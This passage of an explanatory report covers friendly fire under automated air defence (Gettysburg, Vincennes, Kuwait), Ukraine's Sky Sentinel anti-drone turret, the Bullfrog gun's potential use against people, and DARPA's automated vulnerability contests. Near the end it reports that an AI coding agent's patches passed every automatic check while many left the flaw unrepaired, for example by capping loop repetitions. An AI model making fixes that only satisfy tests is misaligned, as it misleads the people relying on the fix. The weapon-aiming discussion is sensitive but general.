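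They believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown" contacts approaching the ships, and the captain ordered the *Gettysburg* to fire.

The first crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was going after a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and a second missile. They lit their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed about 100 feet from them. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

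Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff had already noticed friendly markings on what was supposed to be a missile. But the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. A faster order might not have stopped the second missile, since the ship fired both within about a minute, but the watch officer also did nothing in that time to prevent a third shot.

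This delay is relevant to any weapon with a human on the loop. In this case, several people outside the control room had good evidence of a mistake, but minutes passed before that evidence led to an order.

### Training or equipment

The Navy's public account emphasises human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group and "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that sailors did not press their doubts on the captain. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the faulty IFF equipment and the radar plane's malfunction.

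The Navy's response suggests that the equipment mattered a good deal. Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. One said the problem with how Aegis handled IFF "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, so it evidently thought both explanations were partly right.

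The investigators held the captain responsible because he could have known about the faults and allowed for them. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" may also have reduced the watch team's understanding. Studies of sleep loss make this plausible, but the effect would be hard to separate from the effect of screens that showed incomplete information.

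Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on a blog about naval codebreaking, states that at least one operator received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. If so, the ship briefly had the correct identification and then lost it, which would strengthen the case against the crew. A blog is a weak source for this, but the claim fits the investigators' view that the crew could have prevented the shots.

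### What silence from IFF is worth

IFF can show that an aircraft is friendly, but it can't show that one is hostile. An enemy missile does not reply, and neither does a friendly jet with a broken transponder, as the crew of a British Tornado found in 2003. How much a missing reply should worry a crew depends on how often friends fail to reply:

odds of a missile after no reply = odds before × P(no reply from a missile) / P(no reply from a friend)

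Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one missile for every ten friendly jets near the ship. A missile never replies. If the equipment misses only 1% of friendly replies, silence multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile by 100, from 1:10 to 10:1, which is a probability of about 91%. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles the odds, and the probability is about 17%.

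A crew that does not know its IFF is broken will therefore treat the lack of a reply as much stronger evidence of an attack than it is. But on the *Gettysburg*, knowing about the fault might not have prevented the mistake. A crew that believes all its jets have landed might start with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a missile. Even with full allowance for the broken equipment, the lack of a reply would raise those odds to 20 to 1, or 95%. The false belief about the jets, which was an error about the flight schedule rather than the radar, could have led to the shots almost by itself.

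The IFF equipment on the *Vincennes* displayed a real reply, but probably from the wrong aircraft. A search area that moved automatically with the target might have corrected that first label, but a trend arrow or a calmer operator would not have. The crew of the *Gettysburg* would have benefited most from a plain warning that IFF and Link 16 were unreliable, along with an accurate count of the jets still in the air.

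### Would an automatic mode have done better?

In automatic mode, Aegis would not have been affected by the stress the *Vincennes* crew was under, and it would not have misread Flight 655's climb as a descent. If the doctrine statement had limited fire to aircraft descending towards the ship, Aegis would not have shot the plane down.

But people also write the rules and supply some of the labels. Standing instructions in the Gulf required ships to treat every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", until Crist ordered the practice changed after the shootdown. A machine following a rule to fire at any assumed enemy that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings would have destroyed the airliner sooner than Rogers did. The crew had also entered the track as an F-14, so a machine following a rule based on identity would have repeated their mistake. A cautious rule could let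 a real attacker through if it climbed or copied an airliner's IFF code.

On the *Gettysburg*, an automatic mode would probably have been at least as dangerous. A jet landing on a carrier flies low and toward the ships, much as an anti-ship missile does. It is much slower than most such missiles, so a minimum target speed might have protected it. But that minimum would also have kept Aegis from firing at the slow drones the Houthis were sending. Without it, Aegis might have fired at all three jets, since they were marked "unknown" and had no IFF reply.

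The computer would have had one advantage, because it would not have treated every jet as landed unless someone had entered that information. If the blog is right about the early IFF reply, software that kept a friendly label on a track through a gap in radar coverage could have prevented the shots. That feature would help a human crew just as much and does not require the ship to fire on its own.

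Speed, the usual reason for automation at sea, is a weak argument for it in the *Vincennes* case. Rogers had about four minutes' warning, and the time ran out largely because nobody used it to check the aircraft's altitude or IFF reply. A machine could have done those checks in a second and shown him that the supposed F-14 was climbing. Steadiness is a stronger argument, since the crew's performance apparently deteriorated under pressure, but it supports automated checking more than automated fire. On the *Gettysburg*, faster firing would have made matters worse.

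### Three jets over Kuwait

Friendly fire may happen even when a pilot can see his target and doesn't depend on a symbol on a screen. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and people first suspected a ground-based system such as Patriot. Within a day, the leading theory was that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

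Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, described an apparently genuine video in which an F/A-18 and an F-15E are close enough to appear in the same frame. The damage pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that an accidental launch might explain one loss, but not three. Another pilot raised the possibility that the Kuwaiti pilot had attacked on purpose, but there is no public evidence of this. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF equipment switched on.

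The investigation's outcome is still not public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses and gives no cause. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) noted in September that nobody had fully explained the misidentification.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that the pilot was in good condition and that a full investigation was under way. Central Command has not said whether a person, a sensor or an automated aid caused the error.

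## Machine-gun turrets against drones in Ukraine

Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. Each one flies into its target and explodes. Ukraine doesn't have enough missiles to shoot them all down, so it also uses aircraft, jamming, small interceptor drones and soldiers with machine guns on trucks. In 2025 it added Sky Sentinel, a turret that automatically aims a heavy machine gun at drones. By October 2026 more than 12 Sky Sentinels were guarding Kyiv.

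Much of the public information about the turret comes from people with a stake in its success. UNITED24 Media belongs to UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, which collects donations to buy Sky Sentinels.

### From radar track to burst

Sky Sentinel carries a standard 12.7 mm machine gun, such as the American M2 Browning, on a mount that turns in a full circle. An engagement has five steps:

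1. A radar detects an object and sends its position to the turret.
2. The turret's camera turns to that part of the sky and finds the object.
3. Software judges whether it is a drone or a bird, and locks onto a drone.
4. A laser measures the distance, and the software calculates the drone's speed and course and where to aim, allowing for wind.
5. The gun fires.

The radar matters because a camera that can measure angles precisely sees only a small part of the sky at once. Δημητρίου (2026) notes in *Sky Sentinel, πώς ένα πολυβόλο 12,7 χιλιοστών έγινε κυνηγός αεριωθούμενων drone* that the camera finds targets much more easily once a radar has narrowed the search.

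The gun has to aim ahead of the drone by a distance called the lead:

lead = the drone's speed across the line of fire × the bullet's flight time

A 12.7 mm bullet takes about 1.5 seconds to travel a kilometre. An ordinary Shahed, the propeller-driven drone that Russia uses most, covers about 75 metres in that time at 180 km/h. A Ukrainian serviceman quoted in LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* (2026) said the laser's error is 20 to 50 centimetres and the turret's aim is off by a metre at most. That accuracy is possible only while the drone flies straight, because even a gentle turn would move it about three metres off its predicted path before the bullet arrived.

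The mount also has to be very rigid. The lead engineer told UNITED24 Media that a millimetre of slack in the mechanism could shift the aim by tens of metres at long range. This is plausible, because a millimetre of play five centimetres from the pivot turns the barrel by 0.02 radians, which moves the aim by 20 metres at a distance of a kilometre. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, gives the finished turret's pointing accuracy as 17 millionths of a radian, or 17 millimetres at that distance, which is much less than the scatter of a machine gun's bullets.

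### Does the operator approve or only watch?

The first detailed account of the weapon, Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* (May 2025), said that soldiers position the turret and connect it to radar, and that it does the rest, including firing, "all on its own". ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, also described a turret that aims and opens fire automatically, because even the best operator reacts too slowly to hit a small target against a dark sky. In October 2026 UNITED24 Media wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system", which could mean standing ready to stop the gun or just watching it work.

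Ukraine also has a smaller turret for front-line troops, whose operator confirms each shot by pressing a button. The K-2 Brigade was the first to use it in combat, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026). It is especially useful against drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, because jamming doesn't affect them. In June 2026 a regional official announced "automated remote-controlled turrets" around Kyiv, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast* (2026), but that phrase could describe either this turret or the larger one.

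Sky Sentinel can probably fire without human approval, but it is unclear whether the crews in Kyiv let it. In either case, the turret does all the aiming, while people choose where to place it, connect it to the radar and decide when to switch it on.

Automatic fire is less dangerous over Kyiv than it was in the Persian Gulf, because Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in February 2022. Kabachynskyi wrote that any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city automatically becomes a target. But Ukrainian aircraft and interceptor drones also operate in that airspace, and software that can tell a Shahed from a bird can't necessarily tell it from a Ukrainian interceptor. None of these accounts mentions identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. If airliners return after a ceasefire, a turret that treats everything approaching the city as hostile will be much more dangerous.

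A human can still approve fire on a fast drone if radar detects it early enough. A jet-powered drone flying at 540 km/h takes about a minute to cover the last 10 km. If radar picks it up at that distance, an operator has time to confirm that it is hostile before it comes within range of the gun. Approval becomes harder when many drones arrive together or when one appears late from behind buildings.

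### Why gunners miss fast drones at night

In late summer 2026, Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones against Kyiv. They fly three to four times as fast as the older models, according to Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026). Farrell (2026) reported in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* that most interceptor drones, which had previously shot down the majority of Shaheds, are too slow to catch the jet-powered ones.

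A soldier aiming a machine gun at drones by hand faces several problems, as this comparison of an ordinary drone with one three times as fast shows.

| | Drone at 180 km/h | Drone at 540 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the last kilometre | 20 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Lead needed at 1 km, if it is flying across the line of fire | 75 metres | 225 metres |
| Miss if the gunner misjudges its speed by 10% | 7.5 metres | 22.5 metres |
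| How fast the gun must turn when it passes 500 metres away | 6 degrees a second | 17 degrees a second |

A Shahed is only about 3.5 metres long, so either miss is large by comparison. Darkness makes the estimate worse, because a gunner who can't judge the distance doesn't know how long the bullet will take to arrive. He can correct his aim by watching tracer bullets, but a fast drone gives him little time. The strongest reason to use the turret's laser and computer is that they solve this problem.

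The turret's official description, quoted in the Forbes summary, also says it "never needs rest, never gets tired". That is an advantage over crews who are up every night, but no one has published a comparison of how tired crews, rested crews and turrets perform against the same drones.

Gunners became less effective mainly because the drones' tactics changed, not because of fatigue. 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025) recounts that mobile gun teams did well until the Shaheds, which had been flying below about a kilometre, changed tactics. By the spring of 2025, Ukraine's overall interception rate had fallen from over 95% to 84%, which Ukrainian sources blamed on denser swarms and higher flight. One drone that May flew at 4,300 metres, which is also beyond the reach of a turret with the same machine gun.

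### Confirmed kills and makers' claims

In May 2025 the developers said a prototype had shot down four Shaheds and that the turret could hit targets flying at 800 km/h and even cruise missiles. The missile claim was premature, since the Ukrainian General Staff was still planning to test the turret against missiles in August 2026. LB.ua reported that the General Staff based its praise for the turret's work against fast drones on results "during training".

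Deployment was also slower than the developers had hoped. In 2025 they were aiming to produce dozens of turrets a month. UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026) reported in February that donors had paid for 22. In August a battalion in the Sumy region, on the Russian border, received five, one of which was already on combat duty, according to UNITED24 (2026). On 4 October President Volodymyr Zelensky announced more than 12 in Kyiv and another eight for the surrounding region. Ukraine may have others that it keeps secret.

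The next day the air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said on television that turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5, one of the most advanced models, but he didn't say how many. He had doubted the turrets could hit such fast targets until he saw the results, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. His statement is better evidence than the developers' claims, though the air force also has reason to reassure the public.

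Укрінформ's *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* (2026) reported a defence ministry statement from the end of October that automated turrets had destroyed more than 60 targets in a project in which private companies run their own air defence, and dozens of drones over Kyiv in the previous month. The ministry also said the turrets had destroyed Banderols, which are small jet-powered cruise missiles. But Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, points out that on 14 October the ministry had given the same figure, more than 60, for all the private teams. Either the turrets made nearly all of those kills or the ministry credited them with kills made by other weapons. Sky Sentinel's share is unknown because the statement covers automated turrets in general.

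None of these figures gives a hit rate, which would require knowing how many drones came within range, how many the turrets fired at, and how many got through. РБК-Україна's *У Києві встановили 12 турелей зі ШІ проти реактивних "Шахедів"* (2026) quotes Zelensky as saying in early October that Ukraine shoots down 50 to 55% of jet-powered drones and sometimes 60%, but this is the rate for all its defences together. There is also no public count of jams, lost locks or shots at birds and friendly drones. Every new weapon has some failures, so the lack of reports probably reflects wartime secrecy.

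AI removes errors in hand aiming, but people can still put the turret in the wrong place, connect it badly to the radar or fail to give it information about a friendly aircraft. Ihnat therefore went too far when he said, as quoted by Farrell, that AI "has eliminated human error".

### A kilometre of sky

Ihnat was more cautious, telling the news agency AFP that the turret works at "about one kilometre plus" in good conditions and when the drone approaches at a suitable angle. He also said it was no "panacea" (Ayobami, 2026, *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*).

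A gun with a range of one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres of ground, and Kyiv covers about 840. Twelve turrets would therefore protect less than 5% of the city, and 30 would protect 11%. Kyiv Post gives the M2's effective range against aircraft as 1.5 km, and at that range 30 turrets would protect about a quarter of the city. The real coverage is smaller, because buildings block the view and a gun's horizontal reach shrinks as the drone flies higher. A gun with a range of one kilometre can hit a drone flying at 800 metres only if it passes within 600 metres horizontally.

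The developers' estimate that 10 to 30 turrets can protect a city therefore makes sense only for a small city or for selected sites. Ukraine is using them for selected sites, placing them near critical infrastructure, according to Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer who works in the defence industry, in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). He added that jet-powered drones often slow down and fly low just before they hit, as one did when attacking a bridge in Kyiv. The drone also flies almost straight at a gun beside its target, so that gun needs far less lead than one off to the side. This may be what Ihnat meant by a suitable angle.

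The drawback of such a late interception is falling wreckage. A drone hit one kilometre away, while flying at 540 km/h and 200 metres up, takes about six seconds to fall. Without air resistance, it would travel about 960 metres in that time and land almost on the target. Air resistance would make it fall short, perhaps on an apartment building. Khrapchynskyi warned that the warhead may also explode at window height on the way down, and officials have told residents to stay away from windows during raids.

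Bullets fired at drones also fall back to earth. Land-based Phalanx guns fire shells that destroy themselves in the air, but Kabachynskyi describes Sky Sentinel's ammunition as conventional bullets, which can travel more than six kilometres. Ukraine has put some turrets on bridges, where at least some of what falls should land in the river.

Weather also limits the turret. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a paper that recommends similar weapons for American forces, lists bad weather among the turret's weaknesses, while UNITED24 (2026) says the turrets can detect targets in difficult weather. Both claims may be true, because radar can detect a drone through cloud that hides it from the camera and the laser. The turret would then have the drone's rough position but couldn't aim accurately.

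### What a turret saves

The 22 turrets in the February fundraiser cost $3.3 million, or $150,000 each. At that price, 10 turrets cost $1.5 million and 30 cost $4.5 million. Kabachynskyi wrote that this is still cheaper than one interceptor missile from many traditional systems. A modern Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, so he is right about 10 turrets but not 30. Many other interceptors cost much less than a Patriot.

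Limited missile supply is a better argument than price for using machine guns against drones. The United States was making about 650 Patriot missiles a year in 2025, according to the Forbes summary. At Russia's 2026 rate of 230 drones a day, one missile per drone would use up a year's production in less than three days. Shooting down a drone with a machine gun saves a missile, or another scarce weapon, for a target the gun can't reach.

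Comparing the turret with the drone is less straightforward. A jet-powered drone costs between $100,000 and $200,000, according to Ukrainian experts cited by UNITED24 Media, about as much as a turret. Kyiv Post pointed out that Russia loses the drone every time, while Ukraine can use the turret night after night. The cost of each kill therefore depends on how many the turret makes:

cost per kill = (turret + radar + crew + upkeep) / number of kills + ammunition

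Suppose the "dozens" of drones shot down over Kyiv in a month were 36, and that 12 turrets shot down three each. Counting only the purchase price, each kill in the first month would cost $50,000. If the turrets kept up that pace for a year, the cost per kill would fall to about $4,200. But Russia can choose other routes or targets, and a turret can't recover its purchase price if no drones come near it.

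The Forbes summary compares Sky Sentinel with the land version of Phalanx, which costs $10 million to $15 million, or up to 100 times as much. Part of the difference is that Phalanx carries its own radars, while Sky Sentinel needs data from a separate radar that its $150,000 price probably doesn't cover.

So far the turrets have played only a small part in the war. Russia launched an average of 7,000 attack drones a month in 2026, so a few dozen kills amount to less than 1%. Covering all of Kyiv would take about 270 turrets, even if the circles they defend could cover the city without overlapping. They would cost $40 million, about the price of 10 Patriot missiles, but Ukraine would also have to find crews, radars and safe places to fire from.

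### Bullfrog

The American company Allen Control Systems sells a similar gun station called Bullfrog, which South Korea is also buying. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for a vehicle-mounted air defence system, under a prototype contract worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026).

TechSpot describes a 300-pound (136 kg) version carrying an M240, an ordinary 7.62 mm infantry machine gun, with an effective range of 800 metres. The software finds, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator, who must approve the shot. Keeping a human in the loop is consistent with the company's public position and the Pentagon's requirement for appropriate human judgement over force. Roaten notes in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the company also offers a 12.7 mm machine gun, a 30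 mm cannon and a six-barrelled gun, and did not confirm which one the Marines will get.

The company says the US Army and Navy already use Bullfrog. Roaten reports in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the Army awarded a separate $1.5 million contract to fit it to at least two types of combat vehicle, with a large live test planned for October 2026. There are no public combat results to compare with the Ukrainian ones.

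Allen Control Systems claims that a kill can cost as little as $10. The M240 fires about 14 rounds a second at roughly a dollar each, so the figure covers only the ammunition for less than a second of fire. It holds only if the first short burst hits.

### From drones to people

The company markets Bullfrog as a defence against drones, but its video shows the gun switching from flying targets to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no sign of software that would stop it from targeting people, though a promotional video can't prove that no such software exists. Remote-controlled guns have fired at people before, as the Israeli towers on the Gaza border did for years, but it would be new for software to choose the person and point the gun before the operator had decided anything.

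People are mechanically easier to hit than drones. In the time a bullet takes to fly 800 metres, a running man moves only a few metres, while a fast drone moves more than 200. A developer whose gun can hit a drone has already solved the hard part of aiming at a person. The M240's makers designed it for use against infantry, and software that finds people in camera images is widely available.

Deciding whom to shoot is much harder. During a raid on Kyiv, nearly everything flying toward the city is hostile, and a mistake usually destroys a machine. On the ground, most people may be civilians or friendly soldiers, and a mistake kills someone. A gun's excellent record against drones is therefore evidence that it can aim, but not that it can tell fighters from civilians.

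An army could restrict such a gun in three ways, each with a weakness. It could program the software not to track people, but an update can remove that rule. It could fit a metal stop to keep the barrel from pointing low, but small drones often attack just above the ground, and troops would lose protection against them. It could require an operator to approve each shot, but TechSpot argues that his button press means little when the software has already selected and recommended the target. This objection is too strong when a single drone is in clear view, since the operator can at least recognise a friendly helicopter. It is more convincing when the target is a figure in the dark 600 metres away, which he may see only through the gun's own camera.

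Soldiers would also have reasons to want the restriction lifted. A Marine crew under attack by infantry would want to use a working machine gun, and the people approaching may well all be enemies. The danger is that the gun stays set to fire on people later, at a checkpoint or along a fence. Under a rule like the SGR-A1's, which treats anyone in the border zone as an enemy, the software needs only to recognise a human being to identify a target.

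Outsiders would find the change hard to detect. A Bullfrog looks the same whether it tracks only drones or also people, and whether or not it waits for approval. An inspector would have to examine the software and the records of past shots, and even then could not rule out an update the next day.

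## Programs that find and repair software flaws: DARPA's contests of 2016 and 2025

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has held two contests for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, an exploit is an input or program that uses it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

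DARPA ran the contests mainly to get flaws found and fixed faster. In 2016 people still did most of this work by hand, and there were too few experts to check all software. DARPA (2016) called the process "artisanal" and cited estimates that a flaw stayed open for 10 months on average before someone found and patched it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million servers open to data theft.

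In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about 10 minutes. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Defenders therefore have to get faster at finding flaws, writing patches and installing them. The 2016 contest tested all three steps, but the 2025 contest did not test installation.

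### Seven machines in Las Vegas

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their machines ran on an isolated network, so nobody could help the programs during play. DARPA supplied 82 small network services that were written for the contest and contained planted flaws. Each machine ran copies of the services and had to protect them while attacking its six opponents' copies. The game lasted 96 rounds of five or six minutes.

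Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring system they designed. For each service in each round, a machine earned

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the service still did its job without slowing down. Security was 2 if every attack on the service failed and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents whose copies of the service the machine broke into. The designers multiplied the three so that no machine could win by excelling at only one. A service that does nothing, for example, is secure but scores zero because its availability is zero.

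### When a patch costs more than an attack

Installing a patch took a service offline for a full round, which cut its score for that round to zero. The designers wanted to imitate real organisations, where downtime is expensive.

Leaving aside the evaluation bonus, a service earned 2 points a round if nobody broke into it and 1 point if somebody did. If patches always work, each strategy loses the following number of points per service:

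| Strategy | Nobody ever breaks in | Somebody breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in advance | 2 | 2 |
| Patch after the first successful attack | 0 | 3 |
| Never patch | 0 | 1 for every round the attacks continue |

Patching a service in advance scores better than waiting for an attack only if the chance of a successful attack is above two-thirds. In the final, the machines broke into only 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. At that rate, a machine loses 2 points per service by patching in advance and about 0.7 on average by waiting. Price and colleagues also concluded that patching only after an attack would have scored higher, but several machines patched early and lost points.

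At least two teams badly slowed down their own services by installing faulty patches. One was Raytheon, whose machine Rubeus lost speed after it installed one of its own patches, Computerworld reported. Another team's machine withdrew working patches because an unrelated service was using up the processor they shared.

A security researcher writing as fuzyll (2016) recalculated the scores from DARPA's data in *The Only Winning Move*. A program that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points and finished third, which carried a $750,000 prize. The winner, Mayhem, earned 270,042, only 4.5% more. Mayhem was inactive for about the last 30 rounds because data reached it too slowly, and its score in those rounds almost exactly matched the do-nothing program's. The calculation may overstate the do-nothing program's score, because some exploits that failed against patched services might have worked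 against unpatched ones.

Mike Walker, who ran the contest, said that it had provided "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). His claim is fair, since the machines found and patched flaws in unfamiliar programs within minutes. But under the contest's rules, most of them would have done better if they had left their services unchanged.

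### How Mayhem searched and when it patched

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its co-founder David Brumley explains the design in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018).

Mayhem combined two methods of finding flaws, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see which ones crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program down each path. If a program runs some code only when the input contains one particular nine-digit number, fuzzing might need hundreds of millions of guesses to reach that code, while symbolic execution can solve for the number directly. But a large program has far too many paths to solve one by one, and fuzzing is much faster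 on the easy ones.

Fuzzing found 67% of the flaws that Mayhem discovered, and symbolic execution found the other 33%. Symbolic execution contributed more than its share suggests, because it often reached a promising part of a program and then passed it to the fuzzer.

Before patching a program, Mayhem generated tests that recorded the program's normal behaviour. It then built several patched versions, some with general protections and others that repaired one specific flaw, and ran the tests on each to see whether anything had broken or slowed down. If a patch added more than about 5% to the program's workload, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it appeared to be under attack. The threshold suited the scoring, which ignored slowdowns of up to 5%.

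### Last place among the humans

The organisers of DEF CON, a hacker convention, then invited Mayhem to play in their annual contest against 14 of the world's best human teams. Walker predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the next team. The winners had 113,555.

Brumley, who also advised the winning human team, recalls a line of code that the team suspected but could not exploit, because doing so meant keeping track of a very complicated program state. Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second. People were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, whereas Mayhem could find only the kinds its programmers had built it to look for.

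### What language models added

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to August 2025. It used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, including programs that hospitals and other critical services depend on. The seven finalists' programs ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on large language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, noted that the rules again prohibited human help.

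Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group that includes competitors and contest staff, tested in *SoK* what the language models contributed. Under laboratory conditions, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file, for example, but a language model can read the code that opens PDFs and write a small program that generates valid ones. The models were also good at working out what a recent change to the code had broken.

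The results improved greatly in a year, according to DARPA (2024) and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18, of which 11 patched |

The finalists patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, and submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found real flaws, which nobody had planted. DARPA counted 11 patches for these, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches, perhaps because the organisers had had longer to check the reports. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs, and that the teams patched none of the six real flaws in C. A lot of older software and equipment runs on C, but six cases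 are too few to show a general weakness, and the teams patched many planted flaws in C.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and pointed out that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. But a task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a check of someone else's report, or a bundle linking these. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the teams' total spending as $359,000. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. The $6,600 figure includes several teams' work on the same flaws, so a single good system might be cheaper. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the programs.

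### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A program can check its own patch by confirming that the exploit no longer works and that the software still passes its usual tests. Zhang and colleagues found that these checks often miss faulty patches. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, a proof of each planted flaw and asked it to write a patch. Its patches for 53 of the 63 flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 20 of those 53 flaws had not been repaired correctly.

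Some of these patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. For instance, when a program was stuck in an endless loop, the agent sometimes limited the number of repetitions. One patch to an image library removed the flaw but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The tests missed this error because none of them checked those colours.

The finalists' accuracy varied widely. The winner, Team Atlanta, got 84% of its patches right and Trail of Bits got 79%, but two other teams got only 32% and 23%. Shellphish reached 100%, partly because it ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The language model in the Claude Code test dated from February 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so current error rates are probably lower. Even with better models, a test can catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

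Reliability also decided the contest. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Team Atlanta won by almost 80%, largely because its system kept running. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Mayhem had also stalled during the 2016 contest.

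### From a contest to a network in use

The 2025 rules were lenient about mistakes. A team lost 6% of its score on a project if half of its submissions for that project were wrong. The organisers checked patches on copies of the software, so faulty patches never disrupted anyone's work.

On a live network, the decision to install a patch depends on how likely it is to fail. It makes sense to install one now if

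P(attack) × harm of attack > harm of downtime + P(bad patch) × harm of bad patch

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of an attack before the next planned maintenance, and that it would shut a system down for 50 hours. Waiting would lose 5 hours on average. Installing the patch takes an hour, and a bad patch shuts the system down for 30. Installing would therefore lose an average of 1.6 hours if 2% of patches are bad, which is clearly better than waiting, but 7 hours if 20% are bad, which is worse. Many wrong patches leave the flaw open rather than stop the system, so the loss could be lower, but the owner may then wrongly believe that the system is safe.

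The harm also depends on who is using the network. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) covers a September 2026 speech by Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks. He said the military could no longer put off patching, but he refused to accept an AI agent's changes if he did not understand them, because they might cut off a soldier's radio during a firefight, which he called "an unacceptable risk."

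The contests can't provide the figures for such a decision. Nobody knows how many real flaws the teams missed, although DARPA knew how many it had planted. The software the teams examined in 2025 also came with source code and ready-made testing tools, which the military often lacks for older equipment or software it buys from companies.

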